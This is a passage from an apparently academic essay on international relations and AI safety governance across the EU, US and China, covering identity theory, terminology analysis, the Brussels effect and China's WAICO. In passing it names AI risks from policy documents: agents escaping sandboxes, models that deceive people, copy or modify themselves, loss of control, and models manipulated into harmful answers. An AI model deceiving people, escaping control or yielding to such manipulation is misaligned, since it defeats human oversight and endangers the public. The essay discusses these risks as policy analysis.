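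Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio proposed the common ingroup identity model to explain such results. People tend to favour members of their own group, so they should also favour former outsiders whom they come to see as members. In an experiment published in 1989, Gaertner, Dovidio and two colleagues brought pairs of three-person groups together and used seating and group names to lead participants to see themselves as one group, two groups or separate individuals. Participants in the one-group condition showed less bias than those in the two-group condition because they liked the former outsiders more. Those who saw themselves as individuals also showed less bias, but because they liked their former teammates less.

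Gaertner and Dovidio later argued that people can identify with a larger group without giving up their smaller one, just as a Bavarian can also be German and European. But Amélie Mummendey and Michael Wenzel pointed out in 1999 that each subgroup tends to see its own traits as typical of the larger group and to judge the others as poor members of it. A European official who thinks of "responsible AI powers" may have in mind governments with a law like the AI Act, and so regard the US and China as falling short.

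Research on contact in general is more encouraging than what Sherif saw in the dining hall. Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp's *A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory* (2006) combined 515 studies and found a modest average correlation of about −0.21 between contact with another group and prejudice against it. If both followed a bell curve, about 57% of people with above-average contact would have below-average prejudice, compared with 43% of the rest. Cooperation, equal status and official support made the effect larger, but contact usually helped without them too. Unlike Sherif's boys, most of the people studied were not in the middle of a fight. Elizabeth Levy Paluck and colleagues later reviewed only 27 studies that randomly assigned people to contact and measured the result at least a day later. They found weaker effects for racial and ethnic prejudice, which is closer to what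 divides nations than most of the other prejudices studied.

### What doesn't carry over from persons to states

Two states can't come to like each other the way two people can, because each state is made up of many people. A few hundred diplomats and scientists may work together for years, but the legislators and voters at home never meet the other side, and the next government may replace the people who did. Sherif saw this problem and chose not to rely on meetings between group leaders, because a leader who gets too far ahead of the group loses its support. Wendt concedes that governments depend on citizens who want their own interests put before those of foreigners, and that egoism is probably stronger in states than in individuals.

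The boys also had adults above them who could cut off the water and guarantee that nobody got seriously hurt. No one has that power over the US and China. If a shared AI problem brings them together, nobody will have designed it for that purpose, and it may suit neither of them. Each government can also convince itself that it could manage alone, by defending its own networks or by building better AI than its rival. In Sherif's sense, a goal is superordinate only if the groups need each other to reach it. Preventing the release of a model that helps people make pathogens is such a goal, because neither country can do it without the other.

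Finally, the boys went home after three weeks, whereas a state that trusts the wrong rival may have to live with the result for decades. *Wendt's Blindspot* (2020), a preprint without peer review, raises a related objection. It accepts that states' identities are socially constructed but argues that politics itself limits how altruistic a state can become, whatever the international system or human nature allows.

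### Mercer's objection

Mercer (1995), in *Anarchy and identity*, used social psychology to argue against Wendt. His argument rests on social identity theory, the theory that people draw part of their self-esteem from the groups they belong to and so want those groups to compare well with others. In the experiments that launched the theory, published in 1971, Henri Tajfel and colleagues told schoolboys they had been sorted into groups by such things as their taste in paintings. The boys never met as groups and had nothing to fight over. When asked to award money to other boys, they still favoured their own group, and many gave it less than they could have if that increased its lead over the other group.

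Mercer concluded that relations between states are competitive by nature. In his view, states compete because their people belong to groups, and they would compete even if no one threatened them. If he is right, forming a larger group only moves the boundary between groups. The French and Germans may come to see themselves as Europeans, but Europeans will then compare themselves with Americans and Chinese.

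*Digital Sovereignty and the EU's Identity Between Technological Innovation and European Values* (Coletti, Ducci and Moro, 2025) examines 20 official documents published since 2018. It finds that the EU presents itself as a defender of liberal values and a frontrunner in regulation, and builds this identity in contrast with the US and China. "Human-centric" AI is both a European aim and a way for the EU to distinguish itself from its competitors. Because the study covers texts and not how officials behave, it can't show whether the contrast makes Europeans less willing to cooperate.

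Wendt accepts much of Mercer's case, including that states have a bias towards self-interest. His main replies are that favouring one's own group doesn't require hostility to others, and that the groups themselves can change. Social identity theory is a theory of how selfish individuals come to care about a group, so it would be odd if it proved that states could never do the same. People also hold several identities at once, in what Wendt calls concentric circles. Mercer grants that some EU members have formed a collective identity.

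These replies work well against the claim that states must always be selfish towards one another, but less well against the claim that a group needs outsiders. The Franco-German friendship developed while both countries faced the Soviet Union, and a group made up of the EU, the US and China would have no comparable power to face. Runaway AI or terrorists might fill that role. Sherif found in 1949 that a common enemy did unite groups, but he dropped the method because it leads to larger conflicts. The EU and the US would run that risk if they drew closer on AI mainly to oppose China.

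Mercer's theory also leaves room for safety norms, since he allows that competition can be cooperative. For example, governments could compete to be seen as the most responsible AI power. That might produce plenty of safety testing without any shared identity.

### Scoring the three pairs

Wendt gives no thresholds for his variables, so the scores below are rough judgements.

| Variable | EU–US | EU–China | US–China |
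|---|---|---|---|
| Interdependence | High, but lopsided in AI | Medium | High, though both want less |
| Common fate | Medium to high | Medium | Medium to high |
| Homogeneity | Medium to high | Low | Low |
| Self-restraint | Medium, and weakening | Low to medium | Low |

**The EU and the US.** European companies rely heavily on American AI models, cloud services and chips. The US has one large dependence in return, on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The two also share a military alliance, and a flaw in a widely used American model would hurt users on both sides of the Atlantic. Both have democratic governments and market economies, but their AI policies have moved apart. *How national narratives drive AI policy* (Yang, Luengo Palomino and colleagues, 2026) traces the split to different national stories about what government should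 do with technology, as well as to economic interests. Self-restraint used to be the strongest of the four conditions for this pair, but strain on the alliance, including American claims to Greenland, has weakened it.

Wendt's theory predicts that the EU and the US will keep treating each other as members of one group on security, even while they fight over the AI Act. It implies that American and European testers will warn each other about dangerous flaws without bargaining first. Wendt also expects friendships to last once states have fully accepted them. He compares them to the right to vote, which governments have rarely taken back after granting it. But if European governments stopped believing in American restraint, they would start to see their dependence on American AI as a weakness that Washington could exploit, and they would have reason to build their own.

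The EU and China trade heavily, and China's 2025 restrictions on exports of rare earths, the metals used in motors and magnets, showed how much European manufacturers depend on it. Their ties in AI are thinner, although European developers can download open Chinese models. A pathogen made with AI help would threaten both. However, their main military worries differ, since Russia is the chief threat to Europe and a close partner of China, and their political systems have little in common. Neither plans to attack the other, so they are more restrained toward each other than the US and China are, but European governments resent China's support for Russia's war economy.

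For this pair, the theory predicts agreements that last as long as both sides benefit. Yang and colleagues recommend looking for narrow technical areas where countries need the same thing, such as methods for testing whether an agent can escape its sandbox. Such work doesn't require either side to trust the other's intentions. It could build trust over many years, though Wendt's account doesn't make that inevitable.

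The US and China have the most to gain from each other's caution because their companies build the most capable AI models. Each could suffer from the other's mistakes, and both would suffer from nuclear war or from AI agents that nobody controls. The incidents of 2026 gave some warning of what such agents could do. The two countries are also trying to depend less on each other, with the US limiting chip sales and China working to replace foreign chips. Their political systems are very different, and each is arming for a possible war over Taiwan. Neither has much reason to believe that the other would hold back if it gained a decisive lead in AI.

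The theory therefore predicts limited agreements between Washington and Beijing on dangers that threaten both, with each side watching for cheating, but it doesn't predict a shared identity. Greater danger from AI wouldn't be enough to create one, because common fate is already fairly high and the two sides lack restraint. More talks would help mainly if they led to visible sacrifices, such as letting foreign experts examine a model before its release. Domestic critics would call any government that tried this naive, and they could make a good argument from Ukraine's experience.

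Realists and institutionalists would also expect narrow deals between China and the other two, so such deals don't test Wendt's theory. The EU and the US are a better test. Realists expect their friendship to fade as their interests diverge, while Wendt expects it to survive unless a large shock breaks it. But he counts a revolution in a member's domestic politics as such a shock, so his supporters could attribute a transatlantic break to upheaval in Washington. Unless they specify beforehand how much upheaval would be enough, the break wouldn't count against the theory.

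## Do the three mean the same thing by "AI safety"?

Even a narrow deal on testing AI models requires the parties to mean roughly the same thing by "safety". Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, so translators have to choose between them. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, see a more basic problem than translation. They argue that the EU, the US and China use the same vocabulary to govern different things, and that technical adjustments therefore can't bring their rules into line.

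### Counting which words appear together

Guo and Zhang analysed official texts from 2023 to 2025, including the EU's AI Act, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. They treated fixed phrases such as "high risk" as single terms and counted how often terms appeared together within a sliding 15-term window in each power's texts. They then linked the terms that appeared together more often than chance would predict, forming a network for each power.

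A term's degree centrality is the share of the other terms in the network that it is linked to. "High risk" scores 0.367 in the EU network, or 18 of 49 other terms. Eigenvector centrality also takes into account how well connected those linked terms are. Guo and Zhang use degree centrality to identify what a government sees as the problem, and eigenvector centrality to identify the mechanisms it uses to deal with that problem.

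They measure how closely two terms go together with normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which is 0 if the terms share a window as often as chance would predict and 1 if they never appear apart:

NPMI(x, y) = log[P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))] / −log P(x, y)

P(x) is the share of windows that contain x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. In the US texts, "safety" appears in 280 of roughly 2,000 windows and "robustness" in 15, so we would expect them to appear together in about two windows by chance. They appear together in 14, nearly seven times as many, which gives a score of 0.38.

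| Measure | EU | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest degree | high risk (0.367) | risk (0.388) | *anquan* (0.286) |
| Highest eigenvector centrality | conformity assessment (0.455) | education (0.437) | generation and synthesis of content (0.484) |
| Closest to "safety" or *anquan* (NPMI) | health (0.517) | robustness (0.383) | stability (0.242) |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU governs AI as a product, which must pass a conformity assessment before sale. The US governs it as a system to be made reliable, and leaves each sector, such as education or finance, to handle the risks. China governs it as part of the infrastructure of society, and controls its output to keep order. All three governments have presented AI as a serious threat, but each then assigned it to existing institutions, which recast it as a kind of problem they already knew how to handle. This resembles localisation,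 except that Guo and Zhang believe it leaves the three with nothing in common to coordinate, a condition they call "structural incommensurability".

### How well the numbers support the claim

The American result is the weakest. A word that occurs once falls into exactly 15 windows, so the link between "safety" and "robustness" rests on a single use of "robustness", as does the link to "reliability", the next closest term, on a single use of that word. An engineer's idea of safety also isn't specific to the US. The EU texts mention robustness near safety more often, in about 9% of the windows that contain "safety", compared with 5% in the US texts. Coletti and colleagues also quote "technical robustness and safety" as one of the EU's requirements for trustworthy AI.

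The windows may also be wider than they look. Guo and Zhang chose 15 terms to match the length of a complex clause, but texts that include Biden's long order should have produced far more than 2,000 windows. Their program probably discarded ordinary words first, in which case 15 terms could span several sentences.

By the paper's own formula, *anquan* appears in more than a third of all windows in the Chinese texts, so most words appear near it at least once. "Stability" scores highest, at 0.242, but "evaluation" scores 0.226 and "rights and interests" 0.225, and each score depends on only a handful of mentions. One could almost as easily conclude that *anquan* is about testing. Guo and Zhang also call *anquan* a "super-node" that connects technical terms with political ones, but it has links to 14 of the 49 other terms, exactly as many as "safety" has in the European and American networks.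 Its betweenness, the usual measure of how far a term connects others, is 0.051, compared with 0.298 for "R&D".

The European result is better supported, since nearly three-quarters of the windows that contain "health" also contain "safety". However, "high risk" and "conformity assessment" come from the AI Act's rules on particular uses and products. Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins (2024) explain in *Comparative Global AI Regulation* that legislators began with a product-safety law and added a parallel track for general-purpose models after ChatGPT surprised them. The duty to test frontier models belongs to that second track, so the central terms in the EU network reveal little about that duty.

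Even with better numbers, the words that appear near a term would be weak evidence of its meaning. "Fire" appears beside "premium" in an insurer's files and beside "hose" in a fire brigade's, but it means the same thing in both. The results also depend on which documents are chosen. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and his administration has avoided the word "safety" and now prefers "super intelligence" to "AI". Spill's *How Countries Write Their AI Futures*, a mapping of national AI strategies, puts the US in a growth-oriented group based on its 2025 Action Plan, but notes that the legislative recommendations of March 2026 would put it elsewhere.

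Guo and Zhang acknowledge that officials may not enforce rules as written. But they study only texts, which can't show that different institutions make coordination impossible. Showing that would require a case in which governments tried to agree on a test and failed because their institutions differed.

### Stories about AI and about each other

Governments could mean the same thing by "safety" and still disagree about what AI is for. Yang and colleagues trace such disagreements to national narratives rooted in history. Ideally, they would like policymakers to learn to understand each other's narratives, but they consider narrow technical cooperation more practical.

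In their narratives, the three powers also assign roles to one another. *Great power competition for global leadership in artificial intelligence (AI)* (Landwehr-Matlé, Oppermann and Lambach, 2026) examines 81 official documents from 2016 to mid-2023 and suggests that the three compete partly for status. In these documents, American officials describe a race in which China is the main threat and Europe a like-minded partner with too many rules. Chinese officials treat the US as the leader to overtake, and mention the EU mainly as a regulator and a possible market. The EU regards the US as both partner and competitor, and China as a systemic rival with which it can sometimes cooperate. Competition over chips and data carries the greatest risk of confrontation, while work on norms and standards combines rivalry with some cooperation.

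Some EU documents contrast Europe with the US and China more sharply than others. Coletti and colleagues cite a 2018 Commission report that set Europe apart from America's "unrestricted development of AI" and from China's use of AI to control its population. Other EU documents name the US as a like-minded partner. The Commission's expert group also worried that dependence on foreign suppliers was a security risk because safety standards differed outside the EU. A common test would ease that worry, but it would also make "AI made in Europe" less distinctive.

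However, a country may have more than one narrative about AI. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) describes two American camps, one that wants to slow AI down through collective action and another that wants to win a race against China. Their policies conflict directly, so an American negotiator who proposed a joint test would have both supporters and opponents at home.

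### The dangers on all three lists

The three are closest on extreme risks. The AI Act's preamble lists systemic risks of general-purpose models, including offensive hacking, help with weapons and models that copy themselves. The American accord of September 2026 covers many of the same risks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most developers' safety frameworks have a similar focus: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, advanced hacking and autonomous behaviour.

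For China, the most systematic comparison is *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025). It compares 30 Chinese and 14 American government and company documents, collected in April 2024, and grades their overlap on each topic as strong, moderate or weak. Overlap was strong on the reliability of AI systems and on being open with users about how those systems work. It was only moderate on dangerous capabilities as a whole, but "quite strong" on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The grades depend on the researchers' judgement, and the American side of the comparison relies heavily on Biden's order.

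Siddiqui and colleagues also found that the US and China sometimes had different reasons for the same concern. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-linked testing body, listed hazardous chemicals under "content security" in its safety benchmark, in the same subcategory as gambling and pornography. Biden's order addressed how much AI would help someone build a weapon, beyond what they could already do using the internet.

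China's concern with weapons has since become more explicit. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) examines the September 2025 version of China's AI safety framework. The framework warns that terrorists could use AI to obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and recommends keeping sensitive material on them out of training data. It also suggests circuit breakers and a one-click way to take over the system to guard against loss of control. The framework isn't binding, but Sheehan and Singer think its drafters wrote it mainly for Chinese regulators and developers, which makes it better evidence of official thinking than a diplomatic statement would be.

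| Danger | EU | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with chemical or biological weapons | Systemic risk in the AI Act | Named in the 2026 accord | Named in the 2025 framework |
| Hacking by AI | Systemic risk in the AI Act | Named in the 2026 accord | AI-written malware named in a 2024 standard |
| Loss of human control | Systemic risk in the AI Act | Accord covers alignment | Named in the 2025 framework and 2026 agent policy |
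| Politically forbidden content | No equivalent | No equivalent | Main concern of the binding rules |

The evidence on how seriously China takes loss of control is mixed. A Chinese standards document of 2024 already told providers to be wary of models that can deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves, as Wasil and Durgin (2024) report in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*. However, they looked only for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so their collection can't show how common the concern is. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. After the World AI Conference of July 2026, Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that Chinese regulators were still focused on content. It predicts that proposals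 about loss of control will gain little support and describes joint work against hackers and makers of biological or chemical weapons as more promising.

That assessment may already be too pessimistic. AI Safety in China reported in September 2026 that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and biological risks. It also reports that CAICT has added frontier risks to its benchmark. Chinese officials can take on these dangers without giving up their older meaning of *anquan*. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wrote, in a commentary quoted by China Daily, that the 2025 framework protects national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. If *anquan* covers all three, it can also include testing whether a model helps with pathogens.

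### Agreeing on a test but not on the reasons

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this kind of arrangement an "incompletely theorised agreement" in a 1995 article. He observed that judges who disagree about moral theory can often agree on how to decide a case. One judge might want to fine a polluter to deter others, and another because the polluter wronged its neighbours. They can sign the same order if neither insists on her own reasons. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI in *Bridging the Gap* (2021), though they wanted to reconcile researchers worried about near-term harms with those worried about long-term harms, not rival governments.

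The EU, the US and China could all test new models on the same set of laboratory problems, under the same conditions and with the same pass mark, without accepting one another's reasons for doing so. The EU might want to keep a dangerous product off the market, the US to stop terrorists, and China to preserve public order. Sunstein also recognised the reverse case, in which people agree on an abstract principle but disagree about what it requires. Governments that all endorse "safe" AI without agreeing on a test have this second kind of agreement, and they still have to settle what "safe" means in practice.

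The reasons can still affect how each government designs its test. A content test checks whether a model gives forbidden answers. A chatbot that refuses to discuss nerve agents would pass, even if it would help a user fix failed laboratory steps. A test of how much the model helps a novice would catch this. If negotiators agreed only to "test for biological risk", Beijing could use the content test and Washington the novice test, and both would believe they had kept the agreement. The agreement therefore has to specify the method. It should also list the dangers it covers, because the EU and the US could not accept a common test that included political content.

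Unforeseen cases are harder. Many Chinese companies let anyone download their models, and users can often remove the safeguards from their copies. A government concerned with what the public reads may be content to test the online service with its filters on, while one concerned with weapons would want to test the model with its safeguards removed. China's 2025 framework warns that open models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones, but Sheehan and Singer found its remedy unsatisfying because it only calls for better assessment of how flaws spread from one model to another.

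Governments that support the pathogen test for different reasons may also drop it at different times. If American officials decided that better vaccines and controls on laboratory supplies had made the test unnecessary, China's interest in public order would give them no reason to continue it.

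## Can one bloc carry its rules into the others?

Negotiators could avoid many of these problems if everyone adopted one bloc's test. The EU has tried to spread its rules through dialogue and the pull of its market, China through a new international organisation and cheap open models, and the US by selling its technology. All three have had more success with smaller countries than with each other.

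### What talks between regions can achieve

Interregional engagement is regular dialogue between a regional body such as the EU and another region or a large state. The Swiss political scientist Heiner Hänggi sorted these relations into types. In the purest type, two regional organisations meet, as the EU and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations do. He called the EU's dialogues with single countries such as the US and China "quasi-interregional".

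According to his colleague Jürgen Rüland, such dialogue can help the parties balance against a third power, create institutions, put new subjects on the global agenda, simplify large negotiations by settling some differences in a smaller group first, and build a collective identity. These functions can conflict. If the EU and the US agreed on a pathogen test in order to balance against China, Beijing would have a reason to reject the test.

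Julie Gilson's *Asia Meets Europe* (2002) casts doubt on the identity function. She studied the Asia-Europe Meeting, which began in Bangkok in 1996 with 15 EU states and ten Asian ones. The Europeans already had procedures for agreeing on a common position, while the Asian governments had to work one out among themselves before each meeting. Gilson found that the dialogue strengthened each side's sense of being a region, and that "Asia" took shape partly as Europe's counterpart. The Asian participants began holding their own summits in 1997. The Asian financial crisis that year gave them another reason to meet, so the case doesn't show that dialogue alone had this effect.

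If Gilson is right, talks on AI could make the EU more attached to its own approach. European officials have to decide what their position is and how it differs from China's before they meet their Chinese counterparts.

### Two theories of European influence

Ian Manners argued in *Normative Power Europe* (2002) that the EU influences other countries most by shaping what they regard as normal. It can do this by example, by sharing information, by writing norms into its agreements, and through trade and aid. His main case was the campaign against the death penalty, from which the EU had little to gain materially. Many of the countries that abolished the death penalty in those years wanted to join the EU or the Council of Europe, while the US and China, which weren't seeking to join either, kept it.

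In Manners's theory, the EU can spread its norms only if it follows them itself and other countries see them as legitimate. The EU weakened its example by delaying the duties for high-risk systems. Trump's attacks on "globalist" regulation suggest that his administration doesn't accept the EU's authority.

Anu Bradford's *The Brussels Effect* (2020) describes how EU rules can spread without the other blocs accepting them. Companies follow the rules in order to sell in Europe, and they follow them everywhere if making one product is cheaper than making two. This is the de facto Brussels effect. *EU Digital Regulation and Guatemala* (2025) describes how a de jure effect could follow. Guatemalan companies already paying to comply with EU rules would lobby their government to impose the same rules on their domestic competitors.

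The pressure can reach companies that the AI Act doesn't directly cover. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026), a study with evidence from four African countries, points to audit clauses in contracts and to European customers who expect proof of good AI governance. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) argues that Bradford treats compliance under such pressure as an endorsement of European values. Her mechanism doesn't depend on endorsement, though, and this is also its weakness, because companies would comply only as long as they thought access to the European market was worth it.

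### Does the Brussels effect reach frontier AI?

Bradford gives five conditions for the Brussels effect. The testing norm is that companies should test a model and hold it back if it fails. The conditions favour testing much more than holding back a model that fails.

| Bradford's condition | Testing the model | Holding back a model that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Large market | Met, with about 450 million people | Met |
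| Capacity to enforce | New powers, little record | New powers, little record |
| Strict rules | Largely met | Weaker, because companies help to set their own limits |
| Targets that can't escape by moving | Met, because the law covers any model sold in the EU | Met only for sales in the EU |
| One standard cheaper than several | Met, because one test can serve every market | Mostly unmet, because a company can launch elsewhere |

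A developer spends heavily on training one model and then sells it in many countries. Once it has tested the model to meet EU rules, it can use the results in every other market at no extra cost. But if the model fails, the developer can release it everywhere except Europe. Companies have already withheld models from Europe for other reasons. In 2024 Meta withheld the image-reading versions of its Llama 3.2 model from developers based in the EU, citing uncertainty about European regulation, while releasing them elsewhere.

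The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is the clearest evidence of what companies have accepted. The Commission published it in July 2025 as a voluntary guide to meeting the Act's duties. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were on the first list of signatories that August. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. No Chinese developer was on the list. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

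It is much harder to show that the code changed anything outside Europe. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks for testing dangerous capabilities in 2023, so the code can't have caused those. It may have influenced xAI, which released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the usual report on its safety tests and published one in August, shortly after signing the code's safety chapter. But researchers at rival companies had publicly criticised the omission in July, and that criticism alone may have prompted xAI to publish the report.

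There is also little sign that EU rules have shaped US law (a de jure effect). California requires frontier developers to report serious incidents, but *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) traces those provisions to the state's own expert report and the International AI Safety Report. Most of the leading American companies have formally accepted a European rule, but nobody has shown that it made them test more in the US. The evidence would be much stronger if one of them held back a failed model worldwide and cited the code.

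### Brussels and Washington

In 2021 the EU and the US set up the Trade and Technology Council, which gave them a regular channel for this work. It produced a joint roadmap on how to evaluate trustworthy AI in December 2022 and shared definitions for 65 AI terms in 2023. At its last meeting, in Leuven in April 2024, the two sides agreed that the EU's AI Office and the American AI Safety Institute would exchange information on testing. The council gave them common terms and the beginnings of a common method, but no binding rules.

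The Council hasn't met since Trump returned to office. In February 2025 Vice President J.D. Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and that spring the US mission to the EU objected to the draft Code of Practice. In August both sides committed in a joint trade statement to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". Within days, Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies. In December the Commission fined Musk's social network X €120 million, and the US then barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed Europe's digital laws, from entering the country.

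The fine concerned X's transparency and verification marks, not AI safety. Even so, the episode gave the Commission reason to expect American retaliation if it fined an AI developer for skipping a safety evaluation.

American pressure may already have affected European AI law. In *Why we should cooperate with China on AI regulation* (2026), an interview published by the Stockholm institute ISDP, the French researcher Tom Abram says the delay to the AI Act partly reflects Europe's dependence on foreign technology. He also warns against overstating the Brussels effect, having seen officials assume, before the Act was finished, that it would set a global standard. European companies wanted the delay too, so it is hard to tell how much the American pressure mattered. The testing duty for the largest models survived, which suggests Washington's influence has limits.

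### Brussels and Beijing

The EU and China have had a high-level digital dialogue since 2020. Its second meeting, in Beijing in September 2023, covered AI along with data flows, platform regulation and the safety of products sold online. The meeting produced no common rule on AI.

Chinese and European delegates held a friendlier meeting in Hangzhou in September 2026. They agreed that no country could manage AI's risks alone, according to *China und EU streben nach stärker gesicherter Technologieentwicklung* (Wang, 2026), a report on a Chinese state news site. One European warned of incalculable consequences if AI got out of control, and a Chinese delegate called for more safety research and joint police work against AI crime. But the round table was between two advisory councils, the European Economic and Social Committee and its Chinese counterpart, and neither can commit its government.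 Wang reports no agreement on a test. The delegates also discussed jobs, ageing and robotics, where it is easier to agree.

EU and Chinese rules are closest on labelling AI-generated content, and both now require some machine-readable marking. Abram notes that China has required labels on synthetic material since its 2022 rules. The European Commission proposed a disclosure duty for deepfakes in 2021, but China's rules took effect first. The EU and China were responding to the same technology, so the resemblance is weak evidence that either copied the other.

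EU law may reach Chinese developers sooner than dialogue does. In August 2026, the month its enforcement powers began, the Commission sent requests for information to AI companies, including Chinese ones. A developer that supplied its test results would be following a European rule whether or not Beijing approved. The EU has less leverage over companies that give their models away, since they may earn little in Europe. If the Commission barred such a company from the market, it would also struggle to remove copies people had already downloaded.

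### China as an exporter of rules

China set out its own principles in the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. The initiative called for human control of AI and risk-based testing, but also for respect for sovereignty and an end to "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented a 13-point action plan and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), to be based in Shanghai.

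Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement there on 16 July 2026. The agreement commits the organisation to the purposes of the UN Charter and to "beneficial, safe and fair" AI, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026). Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes the UN Secretary-General calling it a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative. More countries signed later, including Vietnam, Iran and Georgia (Fudan University, 2026). The organisation had 38 founding members by the time China became the first to ratify the agreement, in the autumn, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026).

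WAICO's members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, but neither the US nor any EU country. Participants in the policy dialogue that Tanner and colleagues summarise called WAICO more of an optics exercise than a commitment and said that few African countries had joined. The claim about African countries is doubtful, because ten of the first 29 signatories listed in 360.ru's *Россия и КНР создали организацию по сотрудничеству в области ИИ* are African.

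Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, tried to measure what the organisation stands for before it was founded. Most of them work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. They gave 15 AI agreements and institutions up to one point for their emphasis on each of several principles, and combined five of these in an index:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

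WAICO scored +2 and the EU AI Act −2, the highest and lowest scores in the paper. The paper concludes that WAICO would be the first standing organisation for a second pole in AI governance, concerned with sovereignty and development instead of rights and safety.

The index can't support the claim about safety, because WAICO would score +2 even if it gave full weight to safety, along with sovereignty, development and openness, and none to rights (3 − 1 = 2). Subtracting safety also assumes that a body that cares more about safety must care less about development. China's 2025 plan lists "safety and controllability" among its principles, so its difference from the EU may be mostly about rights.

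Still, WAICO's safety content is thin. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from RCC, a group of post-Soviet communications authorities, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI. Mail.ru's *Казахстан стал учредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества по искусственному интеллекту* reports that the agreement also seeks common approaches to safe development, but only for civilian uses, which leaves out military AI. None of this commits members to testing frontier models.

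Members can expect help such as AI training, cooperation centres and a system for weather warnings, according to the researcher Veronika Blablová in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026). She suspects that WAICO mostly brings together existing bilateral projects, and that Chinese norms will spread more through Chinese models than through documents. Abram describes a similar "Beijing effect", in which Chinese companies carry norms abroad as they expand, mainly for commercial reasons.

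This could help or harm safety. A hospital in Kenya that installs an open Chinese model takes on the maker's choices about what the model should refuse, possibly including political subjects, but no duty to test. Blablová notes that researchers have found some leading Chinese models easier than comparable Western ones to manipulate into giving harmful answers. If WAICO led their makers to test more rigorously, every country that used them would benefit.

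China has so far persuaded 37 other governments to adopt its wording and join its organisation, WAICO, but there is little sign that they have introduced new safety rules or practices. Serbia will test the strength of this influence because it is a founding member of WAICO and a candidate to join the EU, where membership would require it to apply the AI Act.

### American technology as a carrier

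The US has tried to spread its technology more than its rules. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to help companies export AI as a package of chips, data systems, models, security measures and applications. According to INSS (2026), an Israeli security institute, the American strategy is to keep control of key technologies and work with allies, while China relies on open models, low prices and infrastructure.

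The US also leads Pax Silica, a partnership launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. Tanner and colleagues report that ten partners, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands, joined at a summit in June 2026, bringing the number of signatories to 24. At the same summit, the US and 34 other countries signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. Kazakhstan also joined Pax Silica in June and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. Evidently neither requires members to choose a side, so membership is poor evidence that a government has adopted the sponsor's norms.

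Chip exports give the US a more direct way to impose rules. When it approved large sales of Nvidia chips to companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia in November 2025, it required the buyers to meet security and reporting conditions. This is coercion as Simmons and her colleagues use the term, and it can change practice quickly. But the conditions mainly guard against the chips being diverted to China and other rivals, and meeting them doesn't show whether a model trained on those chips could help someone make a pathogen.

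Washington also had little testing regulation to export. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, developers may voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order doesn't directly mention testing. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to evaluate models from five American developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but it was unclear whether the new access would be used in those evaluations.

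American restrictions have made partners less sure of their supply, and a country that can switch suppliers has less reason to accept American conditions. After the US government delayed the release of Anthropic's Fable 5, many Pax Silica signatories wanted assurances that they would keep their access to American frontier models, according to participants in the same dialogue. Some companies are turning to Chinese models, or using both, where American ones are less accessible or too expensive.

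### Competition inside standards bodies

Technical standards bodies are one of the few places where all three blocs still work on the same texts. Abram notes that they are among the last multilateral forums where the US is active, and that China promotes its own standards there. Influencing a standard can bring large rewards, because countries without the expertise to write rules often adopt international standards ready-made. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that Chinese companies, including ZTE and China Telecom, were drafting facial recognition standards at the International Telecommunication Union that could help Chinese suppliers sell surveillance systems in Africa and Asia.

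The most widely shared AI standard so far is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023 by the two main international standards organisations. It sets out how a company should manage AI, for instance by making someone responsible for assessing risks and keeping records. China issued a national version in 2024, and Microsoft and Anthropic have obtained certification. Chinese and American institutions have thus adopted a common rule, and some companies have changed their procedures to comply. But the standard sets no limits on dangerous capabilities, so a certified company could still release a model that helps people make weapons. European standards writers also found that it didn't cover what the AI Act requires, and began drafting a separate standard.

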